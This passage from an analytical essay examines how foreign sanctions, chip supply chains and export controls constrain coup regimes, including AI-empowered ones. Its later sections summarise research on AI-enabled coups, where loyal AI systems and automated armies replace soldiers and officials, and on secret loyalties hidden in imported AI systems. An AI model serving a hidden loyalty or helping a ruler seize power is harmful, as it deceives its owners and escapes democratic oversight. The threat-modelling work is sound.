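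AI also helps defenders. In a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, that ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. AI has improved greatly since then. Tracing companies now sell AI tools to investigators, though nobody has shown how much these tools contributed to the quick freezes after the Binance theft. Cooperation between exchanges, stablecoin issuers and police may have contributed more.

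AI will probably increase the amount stolen more than the amount thieves can spend. A model can help a hacker find a weakness or pass a job interview, but thieves still need a broker who will take the coins and a supplier who will ship the goods. Faster tracing makes it riskier to find either one.

### Whether a new junta could copy this

A junta needs money within months, but North Korea took years to build its cyber theft operation. According to MSMT, North Korea's military intelligence service formed a dedicated cryptocurrency team in 2016 or 2017, after other units had already robbed banks. Recruits reportedly train for three to five years. North Korea also has long-standing networks of agents and brokers in China.

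A junta would need sums that are large even by North Korean standards. Seven months after the 2023 coup, Niger had missed $512 million in payments to regional bondholders. By TRM Labs' count, North Korea has carried out only three larger thefts in nearly ten years. A junta could hire foreign criminals or use AI to save on training, but it would still have to find brokers, and few countries would tolerate these brokers as China has.

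Theft would also be riskier for most juntas than for North Korea, which has few foreign ties left to lose. By robbing foreign companies, the Sahel juntas would risk their access to the regional bond market, and other coup leaders would risk their hopes of readmission to regional bodies. An officer who has just taken control of gold mines or oil wells can raise money more easily by selling their output under the resource privilege.

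Using stablecoins for trade is much easier to copy. A finance ministry can open an account in a day, and an importer in Bamako might have used such an account to pay foreign suppliers during the ECOWAS embargo of 2022, though Mali would still have needed gold to sell. In the earlier model, stablecoins slightly reduce c, the cost of punishment, for a junta with valuable exports, but barely change it for one that depends on aid.

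## Why the constraints barely reach great powers

Nearly all the governments that other states have punished for coups ran small economies that relied on aid, loans or a neighbour's port. The United States, China and Russia rely on other states much less, and they can do far more damage in return.

### What shields them

The United Nations can impose sanctions that bind every member, but only through the Security Council, where the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can each veto a resolution. Under the UN Charter, a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. It can also block its own suspension from the UN, because the General Assembly may suspend a state only if the Council recommends it. Other governments can still impose their own sanctions, but none is required to.

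Nuclear weapons rule out the kind of intervention that drove Yahya Jammeh from The Gambia. They also give foreign governments a strong reason to keep a working relationship with whoever controls the arsenal.

Sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, and the damage grows with the size of the market they lose. When the EU cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, in March 2022, it spared Gazprombank, which handled Europe's gas payments. In *Punishing the violators?*, Erickson (2019) studied sanctions for human rights abuse, conflict, nuclear weapons development and support for terrorism. Governments imposed sanctions far less often than states broke the rules, and a valued relationship with the offender seemed to be an accepted reason for holding back. Erickson did not study coups, though American aid to Egypt after the 2013 coup fits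 the pattern. She also found that violations were rare even though sanctions were inconsistent, so states probably have other reasons to comply. Coups in great powers must also be rare for other reasons, since fear of foreign sanctions can hardly explain it.

Control of a reserve currency mainly protects the United States. Dollars make up more than half of the world's official reserves, and most large dollar payments pass through banks that American regulators supervise. That let Washington freeze Afghanistan's reserves in New York. The United States borrows in its own currency and keeps little money abroad, so other governments have almost nothing to freeze. China, which holds more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, is much more exposed.

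Regional bodies can't do much either. The OAS could legally suspend the United States, but it has long relied on the United States for about half of its regular budget. China belongs to no regional organisation that suspends members for coups. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, which had very little effect on the government but led to ordinary Russians losing access to the European Court of Human Rights.

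In the earlier model of a plotter's decision, these advantages lower both the chance of punishment (q) and the harm it would do (c). The prize (B) is also much larger.

### Moscow, August 1991

The only modern coup against a great power's leader took place in the Soviet Union. On 18 August 1991 a group of senior officials, including the KGB chairman and the defence minister, confined President Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next morning they announced that he was ill and that they were taking power. He had been due to sign a treaty on 20 August that would give the Soviet republics more power. The country was unusually open to foreign pressure because it was asking the West for money.

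Within hours of the announcement, President Bush condemned the use of force, promised to do nothing that would give the coup legitimacy and ruled out economic aid if unconstitutional rule continued (Bush, *Statement on the Attempted Coup in the Soviet Union*, 1991). On 20 August the European Community suspended aid until Gorbachev returned to office (Chartier, *The EEC suspends its aid until constitutional order is re-established*, 1991). *Cutting Off Aid*, in the Los Angeles Times, puts the suspended aid at about $1.1 billion and lists nearly $500 million more that Britain, Japan and Australia withheld. The Community kept sending $400 million in emergency food aid, and the United States had not yet decided which programmes to stop. NATO's foreign ministers met on 21 August, refused political contact with the plotters and suspended official exchanges (NATO, *The Situation in the Soviet Union*,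 1991).

By then the coup was collapsing. On 22 August Britain, Japan and the European Community said they were ending their freeze (Los Angeles Times, *Nations Restore Aid*), and Bush lifted the American hold on economic programmes the same day (Stars and Stripes, 1991).

The suspended aid had almost no time to affect the outcome. Crowds had surrounded the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, was leading the resistance. Savranskaya (2011), in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*, argues that army units that disobeyed orders were decisive, but adds that the foreign reaction also surprised the plotters. Yeltsin's aide Gennady Burbulis told The Moscow Times (2016) that civilian resistance was a crucial factor. Foreign governments were partly reacting to events. The Christian Science Monitor's *EC Moved Strongly To Back Gorbachev*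 describes European leaders hardening their tone once the plotters looked disorganised.

Foreign governments may have helped more by treating the outcome as undecided. Bush telephoned Yeltsin on 20 and 21 August, and foreign radio stations broadcast Yeltsin's appeals back into the Soviet Union. This could have influenced officers who were waiting to see which side would win, although the tank crews outside parliament could already see the crowd.

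### Moscow, October 1993

Two years later Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, broke the constitution himself. Parliament had been blocking his economic reforms and trying to remove him. On 21 September 1993 he dissolved it by decree and called elections, and the Constitutional Court ruled against him. This was a self-coup in the same sense as Tunisia's in 2021. In a memoir published by the diplomats' association AFSA, an American embassy officer calls the decree "clearly outside the law" but also blames parliament for paralysing the government.

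Records released by the National Security Archive (2023) show that President Bill Clinton telephoned Yeltsin at once to give his full support. He urged him to hold democratic elections and mentioned that Congress was considering $2.5 billion in aid. The Los Angeles Times article *Force Will Be Avoided, Yeltsin Assures Clinton* reports that Clinton also approved of the troops around the parliament building. On 3 October armed supporters of parliament attacked the mayor's office and the television centre, and the next day Yeltsin's tanks shelled parliament. Saunders (2018), in *Skepticism About US Intentions and Other Enduring Consequences of Russia’s 1993 Crisis*, puts the death toll at more than 100. Clinton called on 5 October to congratulate Yeltsin and did not ask about the dead. His secretary of state later praised Yeltsin's "superb handling" of the crisis.

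When Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in April 1992, the United States had reacted very differently, suspending new aid within days. Yeltsin was much more valuable to Washington because he was helping to bring Soviet nuclear weapons back to Russia from the other republics, withdrawing troops from the Baltic states and cooperating on sales of missiles and reactors. Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador, thought the United States had no choice but to support Yeltsin.

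Clinton had better arguments than self-interest alone, since some of Yeltsin's opponents were armed extremists and Yeltsin did hold elections that December. But the National Security Archive points out that the parliament Yeltsin called communist had been freely elected in 1990, had made him its chairman and given him emergency powers for his reforms. The new constitution created a very strong presidency, which Vladimir Putin later inherited.

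### China after June 1989

On 3 and 4 June 1989 the Chinese army killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people while clearing protesters from central Beijing. The foreign response is a test of how long democracies will punish a large country for suppressing a democratic movement, although the crackdown was not a coup.

At first they acted together. The United States suspended arms sales and military exchanges within days. In July the G7's *Declaration on China* (1989) announced that member states had suspended ministerial contacts and arms trade and agreed to postpone new World Bank loans.

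The ban on high-level contacts lasted barely a month. In July Bush secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing, according to a timeline in The Christian Science Monitor. Human Rights Watch complained that Bush had weakened his own sanctions by telling Americans to look beyond the moment to a "vital relationship". By September the administration was finding ways to limit the sanctions' effect, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Easing Sanctions on China*.

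The loan freeze had more effect. The World Bank approved no loans to China for about eight months, and its commitments fell from $1.3 billion in the 1989 fiscal year to $590 million in 1990. But in July 1990 the G7 agreed to a wider range of loans, and Japan announced that it would resume its own lending. By then China had made some gestures, such as lifting martial law in Beijing and letting the dissident Fang Lizhi leave the country, but Refworld's *Events of 1990* describes continuing purges of government critics behind the scenes.

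China could also bargain with its veto. The United States wanted the Security Council to authorise force against Iraq, and on 29 November 1990 China abstained instead of vetoing the resolution. The next day Bush received China's foreign minister in Washington.

The Congressional Research Service's *China* (1997) concludes that the American restrictions had been "substantially modified and weakened". The bans on arms and police equipment were still in force, but they did little to slow China's economy.

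### Russia since 2022

Western governments imposed much heavier sanctions on Russia for invading Ukraine in February 2022. They froze about $300 billion in state assets (Firestone, 2026, *Belgium's 'Golden Goose' Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine*), nearly half of the central bank's reserves. About €200 billion of it is in Europe, mostly at a securities depository in Belgium. The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion in Russian* (2026) reported in September that the European Commission was still looking for a way to use the money.

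In April 2022 the IMF expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by less than 2 per cent, then grew by about 4 per cent in each of the next two years. Russia sold its oil to India and China, often at a discount, and its trade with China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to $240 billion in 2023.

Growth has since slowed sharply. According to Vedomosti's *Набиуллина спрогнозировала рост ВВП в пределах 1% в 2026 году* (2026), the central bank's governor expects growth of no more than 1 per cent this year. Xinhua's *Russia's GDP grows 0.8 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) quotes Putin as forecasting growth of more than 11 per cent over four years, but that period apparently leaves out the 2022 contraction. Putin also cites unemployment of 2.2 per cent as a success, though it partly reflects a labour shortage caused by emigration and recruitment for the war.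 Military spending produced much of the earlier growth and, together with the labour shortage, pushed up wages.

The sanctions have probably left Russia considerably poorer than it would otherwise have been, but Putin is still in power. A coup in a great power would almost certainly bring milder sanctions, because it would not threaten neighbouring countries the way an invasion does. China might suffer more from sanctions than Russia has, since it imports most of its oil and sells far more to Western consumers. But its customers would suffer more too, so they would be slower to impose them.

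### Who could sanction the United States

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) explains why the United States is usually the country imposing sanctions. Global networks for money, data and goods tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"), provided it has the laws and agencies to do so. The United States has authority over many of the most important hubs, but not all.

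China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of cars, missiles and other machines. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. The following month a magnet shortage closed a Ford plant in Chicago for a week. In October China announced controls on five more metals and on foreign-made goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules for a year, and in return the United States cut a tariff on Chinese goods and suspended a new export rule.

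China can therefore hurt American industry within weeks and get concessions for stopping. But it used this power to protect its trade, and has little reason to use it to defend the American constitution. The governments that might want to punish a coup in Washington, mainly in Europe, Canada and Japan, are poorly placed to do so because they depend on the United States for their defence. Apart from chip-making equipment, they also supply little that the United States could not replace fairly quickly. An American president could retaliate by cutting their banks off from the dollar.

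### Whether foreign governments would call it a coup

An American takeover would more likely be a self-coup than a military coup, and foreign governments would first have to agree on what had happened. Scholars could not agree on how to classify the events of 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's election victory. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, collect several views. The introduction reviews 13 definitions of a coup and finds that they fit the event badly, because scholars usually reserve the term for attempts to remove a sitting leader. It suggests "self-coup" instead. Drew Kinney, however, calls the attack a civilian-led coup attempt, because armed groups had planned it and its aim was to keep executive power.

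Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba propose sorting such events by whether they remove a leader or keep one in office, and by how openly they break the constitution. This is more useful for foreign governments, though laws such as America's Section 7008 still cover only the removal of leaders. Erica De Bruin points out that leaders can also extend their power by quasi-legal means. A president who stayed in office with the help of a friendly court would give allies an easy excuse to say nothing. In 1993 Western governments supported Yeltsin even though Russia's Constitutional Court had ruled against him.

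Allies would find it harder to stay silent if two people claimed to be the US president. In November 2020 Britain, Canada, France and Germany congratulated Biden within hours of American broadcasters declaring him the winner. Putin waited until mid-December, after the Electoral College had voted. Congratulating one claimant is easy and would show officials and officers in Washington whom allies expected to deal with. It would matter most if those officials and officers had not yet chosen a side.

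### Investors and allies may act faster

Bond investors may constrain a great power more than other governments do. After Trump announced new tariffs in April 2025, investors sold American government bonds, and the yield on ten-year bonds rose from about 4 to 4.5 per cent within days. On 9 April he paused most of the tariffs and acknowledged that he had been watching the bond market. In Britain, which also has a veto and nuclear weapons, a sell-off after the September 2022 budget forced the prime minister, Liz Truss, to announce her resignation within four weeks.

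An ally can constrain a government just as quickly. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956, the United States refused to support an IMF loan to Britain, whose currency was under pressure. Britain accepted a ceasefire within days and had left Egypt by Christmas. But the United States has no stronger ally that could do the same to it.

Investors are also a less reliable check on a seizure of power than on a bad budget. Truss fell because her party could remove her, whereas a self-coup is meant to disable that kind of check. Trump could drop a tariff without risking prison, but someone who had just seized power illegally might not be able to step down safely. In March 2025 the Turkish lira plunged when police detained President Erdoğan's main rival, Ekrem İmamoğlu. The central bank spent billions of dollars defending the currency, but a court still jailed İmamoğlu four days after his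 detention.

Investors mostly care whether they will get their money back. American shares rose on 6 January 2021, and foreign direct investment in China was slightly higher in 1990 than in 1989. Markets would probably react badly to a long struggle over the presidency, which could help the constitutional side while officials decided whom to obey. If the plotters won quickly and kept paying the country's debts, much of that pressure might disappear.

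## What a regime built on AI would still import

Rulers have always needed people such as soldiers and tax collectors to keep them in power. An AI-empowered regime is a government whose rulers took or hold power mainly through AI systems that replace those people. It would depend less on its own population, but its AI would run on chips that no country makes alone. Even the United States gets most of its best chips from Taiwan, where the factories use Dutch machines and mostly Korean memory.

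How much power foreigners have over a regime built on AI depends on where the chips are and who owns the models. A government that rents AI over the internet can lose access within hours, while one with its own chips and its own copy of a model could keep running it for years.

### The supply chain

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs them with specialised software that is also mostly American. TSMC in Taiwan prints the designs onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply data as fast as it can process it. The finished chips go into data centres that need as much power as a town or even a city.

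The shares below are approximate and are for 2025, except for investment, which is for 2024. The replacement times are rough estimates for a rich country that starts with little of the relevant industry.

| Input | Main suppliers | Share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10 years or more |
| Advanced chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of the most advanced chips | 5–10 years |
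| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly 100% together | 3–6 years |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US) | Well over half | 3–5 years |
| Chip design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | About three quarters together | 5 years or more |
| Critical minerals | China | About 90% of rare-earth refining, nearly all primary gallium | 3–10 years |
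| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova (US), Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi (Japan) | At least two thirds together | 5 years or more |
| Private AI investment | United States | About twelve times China's | Depends on the country's wealth |
| Paying customers | United States is the largest market | No reliable global figure | Depends on the size of the home market |

TSMC took about four and a half years to get its first advanced factory in Arizona into full production, even with its own engineers and the cooperation of every supplier. A country under embargo would have neither advantage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet produced a working chip with it. A regime that captured a chip factory would still depend on outside suppliers for the parts and diagnostic equipment needed to keep it running. *Explaining all the US semiconductor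 export controls*, a guide from early 2025, lists American, Japanese and Dutch companies as the main suppliers.

Chipmakers use fairly small amounts of gallium and similar metals, so a government that expected an embargo could stockpile them. It could also order transformers in advance, though buyers often wait two to four years for large ones. Chips are expensive to stockpile and become outdated.

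Money is easier for a large country to replace. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. The report notes that these figures understate China's resources, because the Chinese government spent an estimated $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade. A regime in a rich country could likewise tax its citizens to make up for lost investors and foreign customers, but a poor country could not raise such sums.

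### How long installed chips would last

An embargo stops new deliveries but does not switch off chips already running. Nvidia says its chips contain no remote kill switch. The regime could keep using its existing models until too many chips had broken.

Meta published unusually detailed figures on failures during the 2024 training of its Llama 3 model. Over 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9 per cent of its chips a year. At that rate, 62 per cent of a stock of chips would still be working after five years without replacements, and half after a little over seven.

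The true loss is probably smaller, because a restart or a repair fixes many faults. If only 3 per cent of chips broke for good each year, 86 per cent would survive five years. But Meta's chips were new, and older ones may fail more often. Large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, but that partly reflects when newer chips become a better buy. A Google executive said in 2025 that the company still had seven- and eight-year-old AI chips in full use. Half of an embargoed stock would probably still work after five to ten years.

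The regime would fall behind long before then. If the rest of the world doubled its computing power every year, it would have 32 times as much after five years, while the regime's stock shrank. How much this matters depends on what the regime uses AI for. A model that can read intercepted messages or process tax returns will still be able to do so in five years. But Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that in contests such as hacking there may be no fixed standard of "good enough", because what a country needs depends on its opponent's AI. An embargo would therefore weaken the regime against foreign rivals sooner than against its own citizens.

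This makes a chip embargo a slow form of compellence. Honduras's coup leaders had to hold out for seven months, but a regime with a data centre already full of chips could hold out for several years. By then, the governments enforcing the embargo might have changed.

### China under American chip controls

The closest real test began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The restrictions were meant to slow a rival rather than punish a coup, and they have never been complete. Nvidia responded with the H800, which closely resembled its best chip but had slower connections to other chips. Washington closed that loophole a year later. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that the original rules made too little allowance for how far Chinese companies could get by linking many weaker chips.

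While tightening some controls, the United States also decided to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the decision gives China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have and makes enforcement harder.

China's own chips have replaced only part of what it lost to export controls. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well beyond what the controls were supposed to allow. But TSMC had been mass-producing chips of that generation since 2018, and SMIC made its version on older imported machines. In June 2025 the US official in charge of export controls estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In 2024 Nvidia had sold China roughly a million H20s, a weaker chip that the controls allowed.

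Chinese companies have also smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips entered China in 2024. In July 2026 a senior White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports only his accusation, although its headline presents the claim as fact.

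Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case in which the Chinese company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The chips never had to enter China, so controls on shipping them there did not apply.

The United States acted against this practice on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said its new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule applies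 worldwide and covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, or about 760 H100s. At typical efficiency, they would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a rough benchmark for training a leading model. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a service or test ideas, but it can't legally train a model of that size in one foreign data centre without a licence.

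Chinese developers expect this to hurt. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who say that losing all its overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or more. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, 2026). Z.AI, another Chinese company, has already missed its November date for a new flagship model, which the rule could delay into 2027.

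Chips explain only part of Z.AI's delay. Chinese developers have also relied on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and American companies have become better at preventing it. Those answers are another import, which the table above leaves out. Z.AI also released a smaller model that week that it said matched others about three or four times its size.

Four years of leaky controls have therefore left China's AI industry slower but still competitive. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months. Even under Moonshot's forecast, which comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete cutoff that has not happened, the company would still work at about half speed. A stricter embargo would presumably slow the industry more. But China also has its own chipmakers, a very large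 pool of AI researchers and twice the electricity generation of the United States, so hardly any other country could expect to do as well under an embargo.

The controls also take business from the countries that host the data centres, which are some of the states whose cooperation matters most. The Business Times reported that operators in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. Some of the states most needed to enforce the West African border closures lost business too.

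### Training with fewer chips

Better algorithms are weakening chip controls by letting developers train strong models with less computing power. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the state of the art. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even without much larger training runs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

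About 25,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in four months. Suppose a regime had 50,000 when an embargo began and lost 9 per cent of them a year. After five years it would have about 31,000, enough for a training run of that size in roughly three months. With the right algorithms, it could therefore keep improving its models for some time without importing more chips.

It would first need those algorithms, which the leading companies keep secret. The strongest models may also need more computing power than Kaplan's figure suggests. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the disclosure as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that the most capable Claude models may have used more, since the statement covered only "most" of them.

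Finding better algorithms takes computing power too, since researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

The exponents are assumptions, but they show how an embargo would slow research. If AI systems doubled the research labour while the number of chips stayed the same, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast. To double the pace, the regime would need about 3.5 times as much labour. The AI systems also run on chips, so adding more of them would leave fewer chips for experiments.

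Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Countries that can buy chips also benefit from better algorithms, so the regime would probably stay behind them. But if it only needs AI good enough to control its own population, training that takes less computing makes an embargo much less threatening.

### Rented and owned AI

A government that rents AI is in a far weaker position, because its supplier can close the account. Leicht argues that this could happen to almost every country, since few have leading AI developers. Anthropic first released its Mythos model in April 2026 to a limited list of users, which included no companies or governments outside the United States. In June the Trump administration used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic and cut off worldwide access to another model, Claude Fable 5. According to Lawfare, access returned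 on 1 July.

Both decisions show that Washington can withdraw a service from the whole world without sending an inspector or persuading a neighbour to close its border, although neither had anything to do with a coup. The second hit American allies as well as rivals. A small state whose police, tax office and army all ran on American models could lose much of its administration at once.

Such a government could look for a Chinese supplier, much as earlier juntas found other patrons. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They are part of a draft that would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26 more, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use controlled models through apps, websites and programming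 interfaces. The controls would cover transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad. If Beijing adopts the draft, it could let a friendly junta use a model remotely without giving it a copy, and could later cut off its access.

A junta could avoid both suppliers by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it. Nobody can withdraw a copy already on a government's own servers. The junta would still need chips, but running an existing model takes far fewer of them than training a new one. If foreign companies had built data centres in the country, it could seize them. Leicht warns that countries which turn away from the best American AI will fall steadily behind economically. A ruler who mainly fears being overthrown may accept that, and a weaker model, if nobody abroad can switch the model off.

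Renting AI also makes plotters vulnerable during the takeover. A supplier that cut off their access in the first hours could lower their chance of success, whereas a chip embargo would come too late. But the elected government might be relying on the same service. The company would then have to decide who represented the state, as the Bank of England did with Venezuela's gold, but it might have only minutes.

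## Whether AI could end dependence on other states

At the present pace of industry, a regime built on AI would need foreign chips for many years. Some researchers think that much more advanced AI could shorten that period by designing and building whatever foreigners had supplied. If so, foreign governments would have only a limited time after a coup to use their leverage. That time would depend on who had seized power and how much AI could speed up industry. The size of that speed-up is very uncertain.

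### Replacing the people a ruler needs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders, and a large workforce to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. AI systems that did the same work could all be loyal to one person. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

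In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied and it could not run the country without them. He says such a government might be able to automate their work if it had powerful enough AI.

AI could also change the first hours of a coup, when a foreign government's best hope is to influence officers who have not yet picked a side. Davidson thinks plotters could succeed with a tenth of an automated army if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Condemnation from abroad might still sway the army's human commanders, but there would be far fewer of them.

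All this assumes AI far more capable than today's. Davidson and colleagues have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. AI has improved a great deal since they wrote in April 2025, but nobody yet has robots that could replace an army or a country's factory workers.

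Their argument is also mainly about dependence at home. They accept that if coup leaders controlled only one state, outsiders could stop them from entrenching their rule permanently.

### What the ruler would still need from abroad

Loans would probably become less important. Juntas borrow largely to pay soldiers and officials, and machines that replaced them would not need salaries. Davidson and colleagues also expect that governments could raise enormous sums by taxing AI companies, much as some states now rely on oil revenue. But chips, power stations and robots require heavy spending before they bring in any revenue. A rich state could raise the money at home, while a poor one would depend even more on Pogge's borrowing privilege.

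AI might make trade more important for a time. AI can design a machine, but someone still has to supply the metal, the factory and, until robots are good enough, the workers. A country with abundant AI would gain a great deal by combining it with other countries' factories, and would lose that gain if they refused to trade.

The hardest dependence to end is on technology, above all the lithography machines and chip factories, which no country has entirely within its borders. Davidson and colleagues regard this dependence as a safeguard and suggest that supporting AI development and the chip supply chain in several countries would spread decisions about AI more widely. Governments usually want to bring chip production home for security reasons, but the more they succeed, the less leverage foreigners would have over someone who later seized power there.

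If machines replaced officers and officials, a coup regime would have less need for foreign recognition to reassure them. It would still need recognition to use the state's money abroad, and perhaps to keep its contracts with chipmakers and AI companies.

A junta that fears its own soldiers can now hire foreign guards, as Niger's has. Loyal robots could replace those guards and remove the need for a foreign patron, but only if the ruler could trust whoever made them. Davidson and colleagues warn that a foreign adversary could give AI systems a secret loyalty, a hidden instruction to serve someone other than their apparent owner. A small state that imported its robot guards might not be able to detect a secret loyalty, and would then depend on the seller as much as any junta has depended on Moscow.

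### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could become so much larger than all the others combined that they no longer mattered economically. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

His argument depends on a feedback loop. A country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers today, but it could if AI and robots did all the work. It would spend its output on more machines, which would produce more output, and so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with

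Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y(t) is output at time t, Y0 is output at the start and k is a constant that sets the pace. Under this equation the growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies with the same growth rate keep the same relative size for ever.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40, that they neither trade nor copy each other's technology, and that k = 1/6000. The leader initially grows at 1 per cent per period, and the rest of the world at 0.67 per cent.

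| Time (t) | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The others follow the same path as the leader, 50 periods behind. The delay is constant, but they fall further behind in output as growth accelerates. The formula gives the leader infinite output at t = 100, so it must stop holding before then. Davidson expects growth to stop at some physical limit, after which the others would catch up. The leader could prevent that by using its temporary lead to claim most of the solar energy available in space, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

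Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI that can do all human work to speed up growth very much. One reason for doubt is that output may be limited by whatever is slowest to expand, such as mines, power grids or experiments that take a fixed time. His argument requires growth to keep accelerating until output doubles every couple of years. If AI raised every country's growth to a higher but steady rate, a leader with 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent a century later.

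However, a coup leader who only wants to stay in power at home may be able to let the country fall behind other states, as North Korea's rulers have, provided that AI keeps the army loyal and the population under control.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

Countries that trade extensively with each other grow more as a single economy would. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country must produce more than half of world output before it can stop trading without being outgrown.

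He thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1 to 8 per cent. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would reach about 72 per cent. The same calculation gives China two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it far short of half. Davidson's other route is more plausible, since the United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half of world output. But a coup in Washington might well break up that group.

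No country can make everything it needs, and Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be very costly. He imagines it might cut every country's output to a third. In the example above, the leader would fall from 60 to 20 and the others from 40 to about 13, so the leader would keep its 60 per cent share. He expects output to recover quickly if growth is fast enough, and he thinks the leader would more likely withdraw from trade gradually or threaten to leave to get better terms.

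The assumption that everyone suffers equally matters a great deal. If only the leader's output fell to a third and did not recover (an example that is not Davidson's), the leader would have 20 against the others' 40. The others would then grow twice as fast as the leader and produce 94 per cent of the total by t = 140. If the others lost nothing, they would overtake the leader once it lost more than a third of its output.

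A country that leaves a trading system probably loses more than its former partners do. It has to replace all its foreign suppliers at once, while they have to replace only one and can keep trading with each other. The main exception would be a country whose AI already ran much of the world's economy, since its partners might lose as much as it did, or more.

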